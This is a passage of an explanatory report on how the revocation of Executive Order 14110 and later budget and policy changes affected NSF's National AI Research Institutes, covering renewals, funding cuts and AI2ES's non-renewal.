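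"Not verifiable" means that a claim could not be confirmed from public evidence. One of the two doubtful claims at 90 days was that the Transportation Department had set up a working group and asked several committees for advice on AI. Stanford's researchers found nothing about this beyond the fact sheet. The department may have done it all without publishing anything, or it may have done very little.

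Some requirements would leave few traces even if an agency met them. For example, Biden told the State Department to "consider" changing its rules for certain exchange visitors, and officials can consider a change in a meeting and then drop it. In other cases, an agency has good reason for secrecy. The Department of Homeland Security did not publish the details of agencies' assessments of how AI could endanger power grids and other critical infrastructure, and the researchers accepted that publishing them could harm national security. They were more critical where they saw no reason for secrecy, as with the Transportation Department, and the government could easily have documented what it asked the public to believe.

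Judging by the tracker's entries for the NAIRR pilot, the Engines, workforce funding and researcher training, none of NSF's tasks in the first 180 days was classed as unverifiable. NSF's work was easier to check than most because it had published announcements and named its award recipients. But the label "implemented" did not measure quality or results, and the tracker gave that label to both the Engines and the training portal on thin evidence.

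Stanford HAI last updated these assessments on June 18, 2024, so they can't be used to check the White House's October 2024 claim of more than a hundred completed actions. The researchers also entered the directive on new institutes in their tracker but left its status blank. They stopped updating the tracker after Trump revoked the order.

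## What revocation changed for the institutes

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The directive's deadline was 92 days away, and NSF had announced two of the four institutes. The revocation ended NSF's obligation to create the other two but did not prohibit NSF from creating them.

### The review of actions taken under Biden's order

Revoking the order cancelled Biden's instructions but did not undo what agencies had already done to carry them out. Trump addressed those actions on January 23 in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He told officials to review them and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his new policy of maintaining American dominance in AI. He gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy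 AI, but did not mention the institutes.

Such a review could cover few institutes. NSF and its partners had founded 25 before Biden signed his order, so those could not count as actions taken under it. That left CosmicAI, SkAI and the unfinished competition for the materials and Strengthening AI themes. Research on galaxies seems unlikely to conflict with Trump's policy. Strengthening AI was a more likely target, because NSF required those teams to judge AI systems partly by society's expectations, but NSF later funded ARIA under that theme.

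There is no public evidence that the review led anyone to suspend or change an institute. Officials may have delayed the last two awards while they reviewed them, which would help explain why NSF announced them three months late, but no document shows that they did.

The Trump administration did reshape the AI Safety Institute, a separate body with a similar name. The Biden administration had set it up within NIST in 2023, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He could do this because it is an office of his department, unlike NSF's university institutes.

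### Why the awards outlasted the order

NSF's authority to fund the institutes came from the 2020 Act and the money came from Congress, so neither depended on Biden's order. The agreements that the universities had signed with NSF did not depend on it either.

Even with an agreement, an institute is only partly protected, because NSF pays in installments. FedScoop reported in 2025 that the Trump administration had scaled back NSF's grants and barred funding for work that conflicted with its agenda, including research related to diversity, equity and inclusion. That policy endangered some institutes more than the revocation did.

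TRAILS was still awarding seed grants in August 2026, although it was probably among the institutes most exposed to the revocation. In November 2024 the National Science and Technology Council had described the institute's purpose as making AI development more attentive to ethics, human rights and "communities whose voices have been marginalized".

### How NSF's stated aims changed

When NSF announced the two astronomy institutes in September 2024, it described the program as part of a federal effort to address the opportunities and risks of AI. It said the institutes supported the goals of Biden's order. NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, spoke of giving researchers "reliable and trustworthy AI".

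Ten months later, NSF presented AI-MI, ARIA and the renewals as an investment "to secure American leadership in AI". It said the awards were in line with the White House's AI Action Plan and supported Executive Order 14277, in which Trump called for more AI education for young people. Brian Stone, performing the duties of the director, spoke about the workforce and competitiveness. The announcement does not contain the words "risk" or "trustworthy".

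Neither of these Trump policies can explain why NSF chose the research, because NSF had set the themes in August 2023. Trump signed the education order on April 23, 2025, one day after the directive's old deadline, and the White House published the Action Plan on July 23, six days before NSF announced the awards. NSF may have timed its announcement to follow the plan. In both announcements, NSF wrote only that the institutes supported or matched a president's goals, not that he had caused NSF to create them.

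The research changed much less than the language used to describe it. ARIA kept the three goals of the 2023 solicitation, including alignment, and NSF still promised that it would produce "safer" assistants. IFML's new phase included work on making models more reliable in health care. Training was already an aim in 2024, when the astronomy institutes planned summer schools and online courses.

The new priorities are easiest to see in education. In its 2024 report, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that iSAT's AI partners would help teachers notice which students might feel excluded from a discussion. In July 2025, NSF emphasized the "urgent national need to build an AI-ready workforce", and iSAT's plans included a semester-long AI literacy course. The institute was still building AI partners for group learning.

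### What the AI Action Plan asks of NSF

Trump had ordered the Action Plan in Executive Order 14179, and the White House drew on more than 10,000 public comments in writing it. In the plan, it recommends that NSF, CAISI and the Defense Department's research agency DARPA give priority to three subjects, which the House Science Committee explains as follows:

- **Interpretability:** understanding how AI systems work.
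- **Control:** ensuring that AI systems remain under human control.
- **Robustness:** making AI systems withstand attacks by adversaries.

This is a more specific request for technical safety research than anything in Biden's directive. The plan differs from the directive more on the social side of AI safety, where the White House wants NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. Researchers who study how models work internally fit the plan better than those who study how AI affects marginalized groups.

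The committee's recommendations for NSF cover automated laboratories, scientific data, shared computing and education, but not new institutes. But an NSF spokesperson told FedScoop that the institutes were "a key part" of the administration's AI strategy.

### Spending on the institutes and NSF's budget

Federal spending on the institutes had already dropped before Trump returned to office, from $118.5 million in fiscal year 2023 to $69 million in 2024, with only a slight rise projected for 2025. The Department of Agriculture accounted for $32 million of the $49.5 million decrease in 2024. Its five institutes received $8 million each in 2023, or $40 million together, but the department planned only $8 million for all five in 2024 and requested $4 million for 2025.

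Trump then proposed much deeper cuts to NSF as a whole. His fiscal year 2026 request was $3.9 billion, less than half of what NSF had, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). He asked Congress to keep funding for AI and quantum research at existing levels while cutting climate research and other subjects. Although he had ordered more AI education only weeks earlier, he also proposed cutting NSF's account for science and mathematics education by 75%, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* reports.

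Congress rejected most of this. It gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, which the university association AAU calculates as a 3% cut. But it reduced the account that pays for NSF's employees and operations by about a fifth, from $448 million to $355 million. Those employees run competitions and oversee awards, so the reduction could affect the institutes even if their own funding isn't cut.

Trump requested $4.0 billion for NSF for fiscal year 2027, a cut of 55%, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). NSF estimates that it could then fund 7% of competitive proposals instead of 18%. The request includes $655.2 million for AI, which would be a much smaller cut, since NSF's *Super Intelligence* puts its current AI investment at more than $700 million a year. AI's share of NSF's budget would therefore grow from roughly 8% to more than 16%. Congress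 had turned down a very similar request the year before.

These agency-wide figures do not show how much the institutes would receive. They do show that the administration has tried to shrink the NSF while sparing AI research, the institutes' field, but neither effort resulted from revoking Biden's order.

### What happened to the first seven institutes

The five-year awards made in 2020 came up for renewal just as these budget fights began. NSF had funded five of the seven institutes and the Department of Agriculture the other two.

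| Institute | Lead university | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IFML | Texas at Austin | Renewed in July 2025 |
| iSAT | Colorado Boulder | Renewed in July 2025 |
| MMLI | Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Renewed in July 2025 |
| IAIFI (AI and physics) | MIT | Renewed in June 2026 |
| AI2ES (weather and oceans) | Oklahoma | Not renewed |
| AIFARMS (farming) | Illinois Urbana-Champaign | No federal funding planned for 2024 or requested for 2025 |
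| AIFS (food systems) | California, Davis | No federal funding planned for 2024 or requested for 2025 |

The Biden administration drew up the figures for the two agricultural institutes, so the revocation did not cause their lack of new money. It is unclear whether either has since found further support.

IAIFI waited almost a year longer than the other renewed institutes. But its funding rises from $4 million to $4.98 million a year for five years, according to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*. IAIFI reports that its researchers published more than 300 papers in its first phase. They used AI to handle data from the Large Hadron Collider as it arrives and to make gravitational-wave detectors more sensitive. They now plan to focus more on what they call the "physics of AI", using ideas from physics to understand and improve AI systems. This overlaps with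 the interpretability research in the Action Plan.

### Why AI2ES lost its funding

AI2ES's researchers developed AI forecasts of hail, hurricanes and other hazards. One of their systems predicts when cold water off Corpus Christi, Texas, will stun sea turtles, so that officials can close the bay to boats and rescuers can collect the animals. NSF had presented the institute as an example of its work on trustworthy AI. The institute's director, Amy McGovern, learned by email in June 2025 that NSF would not renew it. It had received $20 million and was hoping for $20 million more.

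*The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project* (Riddle, 2025) includes two explanations for the end of funding. The White House budget office said the program had "wasted taxpayer funds to place climate change hysteria in AI models". Kevin Johnson, who had recently left NSF, did not know the reason but thought the agency might have been preparing for a smaller budget. He said the threat of cuts had "absolutely affected" decisions in his division.

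Both explanations are plausible. The decision came about a month after Trump proposed to halve NSF's budget and named climate research as an area to cut. The only official reason came four months after the decision, and from the budget office rather than NSF. NSF told FedScoop only that further awards were possible "subject to appropriations". Renewal was also competitive, so reviewers may have preferred the other institutes' plans. The revocation is a poor explanation, because AI2ES dates from Trump's first term and never depended on Biden's order.

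In September 2026, Granted still described AI2ES as spending the rest of its original award and preparing to close. NSF had not canceled the grant partway through.

### Renewals without a new competition

The first awards to the 11 institutes of 2021 ended in 2026, and NSF has renewed at least two of the institutes. According to Granted, the Institute for Advances in Optimization (AI4OPT), led by Georgia Tech, is receiving $20 million for a second phase that began on October 1, 2026. Its plans include research on responsible AI for decision-making. (Granted counts AI4OPT among the original seven institutes, but the federal list dates it to 2021.)

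Georgia Tech also leads AI-ALOE, an institute for adult learning and online education. Johnson (2026), in *$18.4M NSF Renewal Expands AI-ALOE's Mission*, reports that its new award runs through 2031. The institute's tools have reached more than 50,000 learners in over 500 courses, and it hopes to reach as many as 370,000 learners across its two phases. As with iSAT, the stated purpose has shifted. The 2024 federal description ended with the hope of making education "more equitable", whereas the 2026 announcement focuses on retraining adults as technology changes their jobs.

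Together with IAIFI, these renewals are worth about $63 million over five years. The prospects of the other nine institutes from 2021 are less clear.

According to Granted, an institute seeking renewal talks to its NSF program officer in its fourth year and must apply by the end of October in its fifth. Outside experts then review the application and may see the institute's earlier evaluation reports. A decision takes about six months. On that schedule, TRAILS would have to apply by October 2027. NSF had already promised funding for its first five years, so its renewal would be a clearer test of the administration's attitude to research on AI and society than its survival so far.

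Applicants in 2026 also faced Trump's order on political approval of grants, which he signed nine days after NSF announced AI-MI and ARIA. The order favors institutions that charge less for overhead. In April 2026, Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies and approves its major awards. NSF kept announcing renewals afterward.

Teams without an institute have had no new competition to enter. In August 2026 NSF's program page still described the 2023 solicitation, although NSF had made the last awards under it a year earlier. NSF had previously issued a new call at least every two years, but by December 2026 more than three years had passed since the last one. It has put new AI money into other programs, including up to $100 million for laboratories that researchers can operate remotely and $75 million for open AI models for science, to which the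 chipmaker NVIDIA is adding $77 million.

The lack of a new competition is the most important change for the program's future, but the revocation did not necessarily cause it. Biden's order would not have required another competition, since NSF already had its four new institutes. Tight budgets, fewer staff and the shift to other AI programs are more likely reasons, though NSF has not given an explanation.

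Most recently, the program's name has come into question. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). NSF has renamed its main AI page accordingly, but the page still lists the "National AI Research Institutes." Granted put the number of institutes at roughly 29 in September 2026. That total appears to include AI2ES, so it would fall to 28 when AI2ES closes, and the number with current federal funding may be lower.
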